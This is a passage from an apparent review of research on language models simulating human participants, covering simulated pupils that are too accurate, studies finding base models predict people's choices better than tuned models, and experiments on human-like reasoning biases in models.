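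More recent work on simulated discussions also separates agreement from accuracy. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that simulated groups reached identical final answers more often than the human groups they were based on. On a version of the task with the same logical structure, nearly all the simulated groups agreed, mostly on a wrong answer. On a subjective task they agreed less than people did, so simulated groups don't always agree too much. Some researchers now measure distortions directly, as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) does for simulations built from two-hour interviews.

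### Simulated pupils

Schools provide a better test than trivia because researchers have records of which pupils got which questions wrong. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used the answers of 2,359 Norwegian pupils, aged about 8 to 11, to 750 questions about short texts. They told six assistants to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old and warned them that the student might not always be right. The pupils got 69% of the questions right, while the assistants got 96% to 99%. The newer models were no better at imitating children. GPT-5.4 scored 97% and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most accurate, scored 98.5%.

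In this experiment the answer is in the text, so an assistant can be too accurate just by reading better than a child, without having memorised anything. Balog and Bakken also compared the spread of individual pupils' scores, using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions. The measure was 0.006 for a second group of real pupils, 0.518 for random guessing, and between 0.634 and 0.773 for the assistants. Random guessing gets far too many questions wrong, but it came closer to the real pupils than the assistants did because guessers' scores vary.

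Balog and Bakken then limited what the model could remember. It read the text, wrote down at most four facts, and answered the questions from those facts alone. For Llama 3.3, the gap between simulated and real accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to 4. However, the simulated pupils still often failed on different questions from the real ones. The correlation between question difficulty for simulated and real pupils rose only from 0.24 to 0.30, whereas two groups of real pupils had a correlation of 0.90. Randomly changing correct answers to wrong ones until average accuracy matched gave a correlation near zero.

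Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested whether models can answer at different ability levels on request. They gave 21 models questions from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the two parts of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each model answered once normally and then as a weak, an average and a strong student. Accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point, though some changes were two or three points. When playing a weak student, GPT-5 fell from 92.4% to 91.4% on SAT mathematics, while GPT-4.1 rose from 88.8% to 91.5% on SAT reading and writing.

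Li and colleagues attribute this to a "curse of knowledge", in which highly capable models are too strong to fail where students do. On the medical exam, more than 90% of the models could answer 70% of the questions that students found hardest. This explanation is reasonable for GPT-5, but it doesn't fit the weaker models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had plenty of room to get worse, since it already got more than a third of the Cambridge questions wrong, but its accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.8% when it played a weak student. Models may largely ignore a short description of a student when they answer multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues deliberately kept their descriptions brief and gave no examples of real students' mistakes, so a fuller prompt might have worked better.

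*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities* placed 11 models on the same ability scale as real pupils. The strong general-purpose models outperformed the average pupil in every grade. Telling the models which grade to imitate changed their scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil across subjects and grades.

Models asked for weak work can also produce work that is weak in unrealistic ways. *SWIM* (2026), a study of simulated student essays, found that a version of Claude prompted to write like a weak student made about as many grammatical errors overall as real weak students. But its errors were mainly misspellings and wrong capital letters, and its sentences were much simpler than theirs. Models trained on student essays produced more realistic sentences but made too few errors. This discrepancy was much smaller for strong writers.

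Simulated pupils can also do much worse than real ones. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HACHIMI-II*, asked a large Qwen model to play real students whose answers were on record. On a Brazilian school-leaving exam in science, the simulated students got about 82% right, against 39% for the real ones. But on third-grade mathematics in China, the simulated students got only about 50% right, against 83%. In both cases, nearly all the simulated students performed at the same level, whichever student the model was playing. Jiang and colleagues call this competence leakage, meaning that the model and the prompt set the level and the student has little influence on it. The Chinese results show that hyper-accuracy is only one form of the problem.

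The proposed solution asks the model to predict the student's mistakes instead of asking it to be the student. The model first summarises what the student's past answers show, then predicts whether and where the student will make a mistake on the next question. A fixed procedure turns the prediction into constraints, and the model writes an answer within them.

One question is about the average speed of someone who walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The correct answer is 12, because the slower leg takes longer. The model predicted that a particular child would average the two speeds and get 12.5. The child did answer incorrectly, while all three role-playing methods produced the answer 12. When the model predicted participants' answers instead of role-playing them, the simulated averages were 83% in China and 38% in Brazil, almost exactly the real figures.

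The method reproduces each student's overall ability much better than it predicts which questions that student will miss. On the Chinese data, simulated and real students were both right or both wrong on 75% of questions, compared with at most 53% for role-play. But a simulator that answered every question correctly would have matched the real students on 83%, because the real students were usually right.

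Even so, the results suggest that the model still knew how weak students behave. Jiang and colleagues argue that role-play requires a model to suppress what it knows, whereas prediction lets it use that knowledge, since it has to know the right answer to judge where a student will go wrong. Writing about someone in the third person can't be enough by itself, because Aher and colleagues did this with Ms. Huang and her answers were still too accurate. Jiang and colleagues also gave the model a record of each student's past answers and made it commit to a prediction before it wrote anything. When they removed parts of the method one at a time, they found that the prediction mattered most.

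None of these studies of pupils compares a base model with its tuned counterpart. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful assistants is part of the problem, as do Balog and Bakken, but their experiments do not test this.

### Tutoring and fiction

Developers want to test automated tutors on simulated students before trying them on children. If the simulated students already know the material, a bad tutor will look as good as an excellent one. A tutor that relies on a language model to estimate what its pupils know may also skip explanations they need. Aher and colleagues give the example of a science tutor that assumes every student knows the melting point of aluminium.

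Exam writers have a similar problem. They normally try out new questions on large groups of students to find out how hard they are, which is slow and expensive. If they used the assistants that Balog and Bakken tested instead, nearly every question would appear easy. Asking a model to estimate the difficulty directly doesn't work well either. Li and colleagues showed models the questions along with the correct answers, and the correlation between estimated and real difficulty averaged 0.28. GPT-5 scored 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44.

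Trainee teachers could also practise on simulated students. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) explains that this requires students whose strengths and weaknesses the trainer knows in advance. A trainee learning to diagnose a misunderstanding of fractions needs a student who reliably misunderstands fractions but can still add, and lowering a model's overall accuracy would not produce such a student.

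There is much less evidence on fiction. Aher and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a story about Alice, a five-year-old who wonders how far away the moon is and how long it would take to get there. In the story, she overhears her father say it is about 238,900 miles away, divides this by a driving speed of 60 miles an hour, and gets 3,982 hours, or 166 days. The arithmetic is correct, but a five-year-old is unlikely to be able to do it. Aher and colleagues present the story as an anecdote, and the prompt may have encouraged the calculation by asking for Alice's estimates. Still, Balog and Bakken cite other work in which simulated characters knew or could work out far more than they should. Such characters would spoil any plot that depends on them not knowing something.

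## Base and tuned models compared at predicting people's choices

Two large studies from 2026 compare tuned models with their own base models, which most of the studies of simulated participants did not do. Both measure how well a model predicts the choices particular people made, and in both the base models usually do better. The average difference is small in the first study. It is often large in the second, though tuned models predict people better there on some simple tasks.

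Some earlier research had reached the opposite conclusion. In *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen compared the original GPT-3 with an instruction-tuned version and an RLHF version on language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is acceptable. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) also credited RLHF with bringing models closer to human behaviour. Two of its four authors, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, are also first and last author on the much larger study that found the opposite.

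### Psych-201

Binz and colleagues publicly asked researchers to contribute data from their experiments. The collection, Psych-201, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people, about three and a half times as many people as its predecessor, Psych-101. The tasks included choosing between gambles, learning by trial and error which option paid best, playing economic games, looking for phishing emails, and deciding whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident.

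The model predicts each response from the transcript of the session so far. Only the responses count towards the score, so predicting the instructions well does not improve it. Binz and colleagues set aside 10% of the participants in each dataset, up to 100, and report all their results on this test set.

The score is the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better predictions. The table shows how three invented models would score on a question with two possible answers that people get wrong 30% of the time.

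| Probability the model gives to the error | Score when a person is right | Score when a person errs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 3.91 | 1.19 |

The last model would be the best assistant of the three, but it does much worse than a coin toss at predicting people.

Binz and colleagues tested three families of models whose weights anyone can download: Qwen3 from Alibaba, Llama 3 from Meta and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model beat its tuned counterpart in almost every direct comparison. Instruction-tuned models were worse than their base models by an average Cohen's d of 0.11, and reasoning models by 0.14. Models further trained to process images were worse by 0.07.

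These effects are small. If the scores were normally distributed, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the tuned model was worse than a random score from the base model about 53% of the time. But a small d can still reflect a consistent difference. Some responses are much harder than others for both models to predict, and this variation lowers d even if the tuned model is slightly worse on nearly every response.

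The practical importance is harder to judge. Binz and colleagues don't state whether they calculated d from the scatter between single responses or between participants. Averaging each participant's responses first would remove much of the scatter and produce a larger d from the same predictions. The results show that tuning usually makes predictions worse, but a researcher can't use a d of 0.11 to estimate how much the results of a simulated experiment would differ from those of a real one.

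Prompt format does not explain the gap. Developers normally wrap a tuned model's input in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Binz and colleagues left the template out because adding it made the instruction-tuned models worse at predicting people, especially those in the Qwen3 family. The main results therefore use the format that suits the tuned models better.

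### Overconfidence and changed predictions

One possible explanation is that tuning makes models put nearly all their probability on one answer. In the example above, the model that gives the error a 2% probability and the model that gives it 30% both favour the right answer, so if each had to name a single answer, both would match people 70% of the time. If tuning only sharpened a model's probabilities, it would worsen the negative log-likelihood but leave the share of matching answers unchanged.

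Binz and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on the experiments with a fixed set of options, and it was consistently lower for the tuned models. So tuning also changes which answer gets the highest probability, often away from the one people choose. A model that knew the right answer more often would match more people on questions that most people answer correctly, so the losses must come from tasks where most people make a mistake, or where the choice depends on something other than knowledge.

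Binz and colleagues conclude only that determinism can't be the sole cause, which leaves open how much of the gap it explains. One way to find out would be to flatten each tuned model's probabilities before scoring them, using

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

where $p_i$ is the original probability of option $i$ and $T$ is a number above 1. In the two-answer example, setting $T$ to 4.6 turns 98% and 2% into 70% and 30%, and the worst of the three models becomes as good as the best. If flattening removed most of the gap in Psych-201, researchers could correct tuned models without retraining them. Binz and colleagues do not report such a test.

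### Newer models and different kinds of task

The gap has grown over successive generations of Qwen. The average d for instruction-tuned models was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Meanwhile, the base models became better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues take this as a sign that developments in post-training are driving models further from human behaviour.

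This is plausible, but the trend comes from one developer. A gap can also widen because base models improve while tuned models stay the same, so new assistants may predict people no worse than old ones. Still, the widening gap suggests that tuned models don't get the full benefit of better pretraining. The improvement in base models also counts against the idea that more capable models are necessarily less human-like.

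The best model overall was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, from an older generation. Its average score of 1.557 is equivalent to giving every actual response a probability of about 21%. This is better than it may sound because some of the experiments allow a very large number of responses, for example when people say which word comes to mind. Alibaba has not released base models of this size for its latest generations, so researchers who want a large base model may have to use an older one.

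Tuning made predictions worse in every type of experiment. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives averages from the study's chart of 0.18 for psycholinguistics, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on psycholinguistic tasks because they are models of human language, and that tuning moves them away from this. In reasoning tasks, people rely on mental shortcuts. Base models may have picked up these shortcuts from text, and training for correct answers could overwrite them.

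The second explanation is close to the one Aher and colleagues proposed for hyper-accuracy. It would also apply to some of the psycholinguistic tasks, such as the one where a participant failed to recognise "seaplane" as a word. But there is no correct answer when people say which word comes to mind or how similar two meanings are. If tuning makes models worse at predicting those responses too, a preference for true answers can't be the whole reason.

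Other researchers have cited the Psych-201 comparison as a reason to start from base models rather than tuned ones. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes the fourteen models they trained to predict people's choices, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

### Describing the participant

Researchers who simulate people often use a persona prompt, which describes a person before asking a question. Psych-201 includes details about many of its participants, so Binz and colleagues could test whether a true description helps a model predict what that person did. They wrote the details as an interview, in which, for example, the interviewer asks the participant's age and the participant answers 35. They also included gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results when available.

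The descriptions made almost no difference to how well base or instruction-tuned models predicted people's choices. The effect size (d) ranged from −0.02, which is slightly worse, to 0.02. It was no larger in experiments on child development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

Persona prompts may still affect what a model produces. Earlier studies found that they can give realistic results for whole populations, whereas Binz and colleagues tested individuals. A set of personas might produce about the right mixture of answers without matching any answer to the right person.

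Persona descriptions may also add little because the transcripts already include the person's earlier choices. By the fiftieth choice in an experiment, the model's input contains the previous 49, which probably reveal more about how cautious someone is than their age and nationality do. A researcher simulating a new survey has no earlier choices to include. Scoring only the first response in each session would show whether personas help when the model has no other information about the person.

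### Predicting moves in games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models from 23 families, ranging from about 135 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to predict 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of multi-round game: bargaining over a sum of money, deciding whether to believe a seller, negotiating a price, and playing two games with fixed payoffs.

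In the bargaining game, Alice and Bob take turns proposing how to divide a sum such as $100, and they can often send each other messages with their proposals. If one accepts the other's proposal, the game ends. Otherwise it moves to the next round, and the money loses value to each player, which the instructions describe as inflation. If the game runs out of rounds, both get nothing. A person plays one of the roles, and the models predict whether that person accepts or rejects each offer.

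Economic theory gives a precise answer to what a purely self-interested player should do. Suppose that the number of rounds has no limit and both players know how fast the money loses value. If money that Alice receives one round later is worth a fraction $\delta_1$ of its present value to her, and the same fraction for Bob is $\delta_2$, then Bob should accept any share of at least

$$\frac{\delta_2(1-\delta_1)}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}.$$

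If both fractions are 0.9, he should accept $47.37 of the $100 and reject anything less. This threshold is the same in every round, however Alice has behaved. A real person who has just received three insulting offers may well reject a fourth that he should accept in theory, so predicting his choice well requires accounting for the earlier rounds.

Shapira and colleagues gave the models a prompt containing the rules, the participant's role and everything that had happened so far, ending with an unfinished line of data where the decision should come next. They read the probabilities of the possible decisions, rather than letting the models write an answer, and rescaled them to total 100%, as Aher and colleagues did. For instance, if a model gives 60% to "accept", 30% to "reject" and 10% to other words, its prediction is a 67% chance of acceptance.

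They then calculated the correlation between these predictions and what people did, counting an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. To exclude uninformative comparisons, they removed a pair from a game if either model gave less than 80% of its probability, on average, to the permitted decisions. They also removed a pair if both models had a correlation below 0.3.

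The table gives the number of wins in the repeated games, followed by the results for first rounds and for two simpler tasks.

| Task | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Believing a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games with fixed payoffs | 81 | 13 |
| **All repeated games** | **213** | **22** |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
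| Believing a seller, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiating a price, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's correlation with people's decisions was higher than the tuned model's by a median of 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation, but only 0.11 in the repeated games with fixed payoffs. The gap was smaller among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Even the best base models had correlations of only about 0.4 to 0.5, so they failed to predict much of what people did.

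Overconfidence can't explain differences of this size. Suppose people's true chance of accepting varies evenly from 0% to 100% across a set of offers. A model that gave exactly these probabilities would have a correlation of 0.58 with their decisions. If it rounded each probability to 0 or 1, the correlation would fall to 0.50. In bargaining, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B had a correlation of 0.39 and the tuned version −0.27. The tuned model therefore tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people refused, which rounding good predictions would not cause.

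Shapira and colleagues also checked whether prompt format favoured the base models. In the main comparison, base models received plain text and tuned models received their usual chat template. When both received plain text, the base models still won five times as often as the tuned models. The ratio was about the same when both received the chat template, which the base models had never been trained on. Both ratios are well below the 9.7 to 1 of the main comparison, so format may account for part of the lead.

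Rewording the instructions made little difference. When the prompt asked the models to predict what a participant had decided, base models won 105 comparisons and tuned models won three. Asking for a prediction helped much more in Jiang and colleagues' study of simulated pupils, but their model wrote out its prediction before answering, whereas Shapira and colleagues read the probabilities directly. Asking for a prediction may help only if the model has a chance to work it out.

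Base models also need a carefully prepared prompt. When the prompt had a looser ending, such as "Answer:", the probability these models assigned to the permitted decisions dropped from about 90% to below 10%, and Shapira and colleagues could not use the results.

### Simple choices and first rounds

Shapira and colleagues expected tuned models to do better where people behave roughly as theory recommends, so they added two simpler tasks. The first used 2,416 games in which two players each choose once between two options. The second used 1,001 choices between lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) against an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1). For each problem, the models predicted the share of people who chose each option. Tuned models won most of the comparisons in both tasks.

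Tuned models also won more often than base models in the first rounds of three of the repeated games. From the second round on, base models won by 82 to 4 in bargaining and 56 to 1 in negotiation. The lead also changed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Tuned models won 20 of 32 comparisons in the first three rounds but only 23 of 116 in the next four.

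Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern as a normative bias. Tuning rewards responses that raters approve of, so a tuned model learns to predict how people think they should behave. These predictions are fairly accurate for a simple, unfamiliar choice between strangers, where people have no reason to bear a grudge. When a game lasts several rounds, people reward kindness, punish greed and adjust to what the other player has done, but tuned models give too little weight to this behaviour.

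They support this explanation with the Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The equilibrium predicted people's choices fairly well, with a correlation of 0.62. The tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models.

Shapira and colleagues argue that a tuned model keeps what it learned in pretraining, and that tuning changes which patterns of behaviour it expresses. They reject the simpler explanation that tuning damages a model and makes it forget some of what it learned. A damaged model, they argue, would do worse at everything, whereas tuned models predict people's choices better than base models do in lotteries and one-shot games.

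The argument rules out general damage, but not the loss of a particular skill. Tuning could make a model better at reading a table of payoffs while making it worse at following one person's behaviour through a long record. This would produce the same reversal without any preference for ideal behaviour. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every alternative.

Shapira and colleagues also use "normative" for both what people approve of and what game theory prescribes, which can conflict. Raters probably approve of cooperation and fairness, but the Nash equilibrium of a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to defect. Evidence that tuned models are closer to the equilibrium therefore doesn't show that they predict what people approve of. Tuning may instead favour textbook answers, which Shapira and colleagues mention as another likely influence. They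 did not measure which moves raters would approve of in these games.

The evidence for the reversals is also weaker than for the main result. Of the three first-round results in the table, only the bargaining result is statistically significant. In bargaining and negotiation, a later round happens only if nobody has accepted an offer, so later decisions come from a different mixture of people and offers. The change after the first round could partly reflect that mixture instead of the growing history.

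The result for one-shot games has a more serious inconsistency. The paper's appendix lists each model's correlation with people's choices in these games, and none is above 0.16. A pair passed the filter only if at least one of its correlations reached 0.3, so none of the 71 pairs should have counted. The appendix may describe a different version of the analysis. Until somebody resolves this, the lotteries are better evidence that tuning can help.

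### How far the results reach

In a count of wins, a lead of 0.01 in correlation counts the same as a lead of 0.60. In the lottery task, the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.67 with people's choices, compared with 0.19 for the base version. But the base model was ahead in at least 14 of the 19 Qwen pairs with 4 billion parameters or more. The best tuned model had a correlation of 0.82 and the best base model 0.81, so a researcher who could choose any model would gain almost nothing from tuning.

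The filters, which removed more than half of the 480 possible comparisons in the repeated games, also made the result much more lopsided. Without them, base models still win clearly, by 380 to 100. Shapira and colleagues calculated their tiny p-values as if every comparison were independent, but 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models and some models appear in two pairs. Stronger evidence for the main result is that base models won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest families.

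All the people in the repeated games played against language models. Participants in the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games did not know this, and those in the games with fixed payoffs knew only that it was possible. Their decisions were real, but they were reacting to offers and messages written by a program. People might retaliate more, or less, against human opponents who hold grudges.

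Neither study includes the leading commercial assistants, because their developers don't release base versions. Shapira and colleagues point out that the base models' lead grew with model size in their tests, and the Qwen results suggest it also grows with newer tuning. Both trends give some reason to expect a gap in the commercial models, but a much larger model with different training might not follow them.

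The two studies' results also differ on gambles. Tuning made predictions worse in every domain of Psych-201, including risky choice, but tuned models predicted better in most of the lottery comparisons. The choice of models could be one reason, since the Psych-201 comparison relies partly on Qwen, whose larger base models also did well on lotteries. The studies also use different measures. Negative log-likelihood penalises overconfidence heavily, while correlation barely penalises it.

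Another possible reason is that a Psych-201 transcript includes all of the participant's earlier choices. Someone who has picked the safe option ten times will probably pick it again, whether or not that is the best choice in theory. In this respect, a long series of gambles is more like a repeated game than a single lottery. If base models lead mainly because they make better use of this history, their lead in Psych-201 should grow over the course of each session.

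A similar mixture may explain why the gap in Psych-201 was relatively small for economic games. That category draws on the same studies that Shapira and colleagues used for their one-shot games and their repeated games with fixed payoffs. If tuning improves prediction in the one-shot games and worsens it in the repeated ones, the two effects would partly cancel out in the average.

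## Tests of reasoning errors and reading, where results conflict

In Psych-201, tuning worsened predictions of people's responses most in psycholinguistic and reasoning tasks. Smaller laboratory studies have examined both kinds of task more closely, with results that appear to conflict. In some, human-like errors disappear from newer assistants, while in others tuning creates those errors or RLHF brings models closer to people. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how capable the models were and what the experimenters asked them to do.

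### Trick questions

A rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. How much does the rice cooker cost? The correct answer is $80, since the food processor then costs $120. The tempting wrong answer is $160, from subtracting 40 from 200.

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave a series of models 150 new versions of items from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to test whether people check an answer that comes easily to mind. Another 50 questions contained a false assumption. One asked where whales have their gills, though whales have none.

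Hagendorff and Fabi sorted the answers into correct, intuitive (the tempting mistake) and atypical (any other mistake). Early models such as GPT-1 gave atypical answers about 81% of the time, mostly because they could not do the arithmetic and lacked the necessary knowledge. LLaMA, a much larger base model, gave the intuitive answer 63% of the time. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, text-davinci-003 gave the intuitive answer to 87% of the questions and the correct answer to only 5%. The later models ChatGPT and GPT-4 instead answered most questions correctly, with scores of 79.5% and 97% across all 200 questions.

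The participants that text-davinci-003 simulated were far too accurate about facts, yet the same model fell for most of the trick questions. Ignorance does not explain these errors, because the model passed every time Hagendorff and Fabi checked whether it had the knowledge needed to spot the false assumptions, and it solved all the price questions once they removed the phrase "more than". A tuned model can therefore know the relevant facts and still make the mistakes that people are prone to.

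OpenAI has not published enough detail to show what changed between text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT. Hagendorff and Fabi think OpenAI probably trained the newer models to work through problems in steps. But telling text-davinci-003 to think step by step raised its score on the Cognitive Reflection Test to only 18%. Showing it examples with correct answers worked much better. With 45 examples, it got 77.5% of all the questions right, almost as many as ChatGPT. The study has no matched pairs of models, so it can't separate the effect of tuning from that of larger models and better pretraining.

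### Predicting gamblers

Reasoning step by step also changes how models expect people to behave. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles. They defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. An 80% chance of $4,000 has an expected value of $3,200, so by this standard a rational person would choose it over a certain $3,000.

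The models predicted what a participant would choose, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The table shows how strongly their predictions correlated with people's choices and with the expected-value rule.

| Model and method | Correlation with people | Correlation with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, direct | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3-70B, with reasoning | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, direct | 0.60 | 0.41 |
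| GPT-4 Turbo, with reasoning | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated with the rule at only 0.48, but when the models reasoned, they predicted that people would follow it almost perfectly. Their predictions also stopped varying. In a trial on 1,000 problems, a model that reasoned first gave the same answer to a problem every time, so a simulated crowd would all have made the same choice on each gamble.

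Reasoning also raised the correlation with people, but correlation ignores scale, and the average squared gap between predicted and actual shares grew for three of the four models that Liu and colleagues tested both ways. The models did more than calculate expected values. A forecaster who always followed the expected-value rule would have had a correlation of 0.48 with people, while GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.64, so its departures from the rule must mostly have been in the same direction as people's. It could partly predict when people are irrational, but it predicted irrational choices too rarely. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had done.

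In a second experiment, the task was to judge how strongly someone's choice between sets of sweets suggests that they like a particular sweet. Earlier research had found that people make such judgments as if others chose rationally. GPT-4o did the same when it reasoned first, and its ranking of 47 choices had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. It therefore imitated people's judgments of others' choices much better than it imitated their gambling. Liu and colleagues did not compare base models with their tuned versions, so it is unclear how much tuning contributed to these results.

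### Errors that appear after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base and tuned models on three well-known effects and found that the tuned models were more prone to human biases.

The certainty effect is people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. But when both probabilities are divided by four, people tend to choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000, a switch that someone with consistent preferences would not make.

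Suppose shoppers are choosing between a cheap phone and a better, more expensive one. In the decoy effect, adding a third phone that is clearly worse than the expensive one, but not clearly worse than the cheap one, makes the expensive phone more popular, even though hardly anyone buys the third. A decoy can also favour the cheaper product.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by how believable its conclusion is. For example, people tend to accept that if all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, then some diamonds are transparent. This does not follow, because the transparent gems might all be of other kinds. People make this mistake less often when the same argument is about made-up objects.

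For each effect, Itzhak and colleagues compared a version of the question that should trigger the bias with a control version that should not. The bias score is

$$B = s_{\text{treatment}} - s_{\text{control}},$$

where $s$ is the share of questions on which the model picks the answer that the bias favours. A model that picks it 90% of the time with the trigger and 70% without it scores 0.20. A negative score means a shift in the opposite direction from people's. The table gives the scores for three base models, each followed by a tuned version.

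| Effect | davinci | text-davinci-003 | T5 | Flan-T5 | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Decoy, cheaper product | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Decoy, expensive product | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

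The tuned model scores higher in 14 of the 15 comparisons, though a few of the differences are not statistically significant. Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct had instruction tuning but no RLHF, so learning from examples seems enough to produce the effect.

A model can score near zero for bias without being rational. In the decoy experiment, davinci chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was, so a decoy could hardly affect its choice. Some base models may show little bias because their answers barely depend on the question. When Itzhak and colleagues gave the base version of Mistral a few unrelated examples of the question format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples, so unfamiliarity with the format is at best part of the explanation.

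The two studies largely agree about the models they share, although these results look like the opposite of what Hagendorff and Fabi found. In both, text-davinci-003 makes many human-like errors, and GPT-4 makes fewer on questions that have a correct answer. Given one example of the format, text-davinci-003 had a certainty score of 0.43 and GPT-4 had a score of 0.20. GPT-4 also had slightly less belief bias. Only the decoy effect was stronger in GPT-4, with a score for expensive products of 0.38, compared with 0.00 for text-davinci-003.

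Much of the conflict therefore comes from differences in the age of the models tested. A weak model answers more or less at random. A better one understands the question well enough to give the biased answer, and a still better one avoids the bias if the question has a correct answer. Biases therefore seem to emerge in studies that compare the first two kinds of model and to disappear in studies that compare the last two.

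There is no correct answer to the question of which phone to buy, so there is no particular reason to expect a more accurate model to resist a decoy. Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in a large set of experiments from psychology and economics. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like responses on tasks about preferences, but the advanced large models often gave rational responses on tasks about beliefs, where people estimate what is true. The study compares models by generation and size, not base models with tuned ones, but the pattern is what one would expect if developers reward correct answers.

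### Whether tuning creates the biases

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, then investigated where the biases come from. They chose two base models that had responded differently to instruction tuning. T5's scores had all risen, while those of an early OLMo model had moved in both directions. Tuning gave OLMo one human bias, as its belief bias on invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53. It also gave OLMo two biases opposite to people's, as its belief bias on valid arguments fell from 0.04 to −0.32 and its certainty score fell from 0.00 to −0.13.

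The researchers then tuned each base model on its own instruction data and on the other's, repeated this three times with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. If the instruction data create the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar bias profiles. If pretraining creates them, models built on the same base should have similar profiles whatever data they were tuned on.

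The profiles grouped better by base model than by instruction data. On a scale from 0 (no grouping) to 1 (perfectly separate groups), grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers gave the same result. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases mainly originate in pretraining and that tuning only adjusts them.

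The conclusion is plausible, though a score of 0.104 still means the groups overlap a great deal. T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture, so "pretraining" here covers everything about the base model. More importantly, every model in this comparison had been tuned, so the experiment can show whether the base model or the instruction data better explains the differences between tuned models, but not whether the biases would have appeared without tuning. It is therefore compatible with the earlier study. Pretraining on text could give base models tendencies that hardly show in their answers until tuning teaches them to answer questions.

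### Biases that people do not have

A positive bias score shows that a model shifts in the same direction as people, but the size of the shift may still be wrong, and Itzhak and colleagues had no human scores to compare it with. A model may also shift in response to things that would not affect a person. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with survey questions in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, using some wording changes that affect people's answers and others that do not.

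People are more likely to agree with a statement if the question invites agreement, such as by starting with "Wouldn't you agree". They may also answer differently if a question asks about forbidding something instead of not allowing it. In written surveys, they favour options near the top of the list. Removing the middle option from a scale pushes people towards mild agreement or disagreement. If the scale keeps its middle option and adds "don't know", some people without an opinion choose "don't know" over the middle option. Typing errors and scrambled letters don't noticeably change people's answers.

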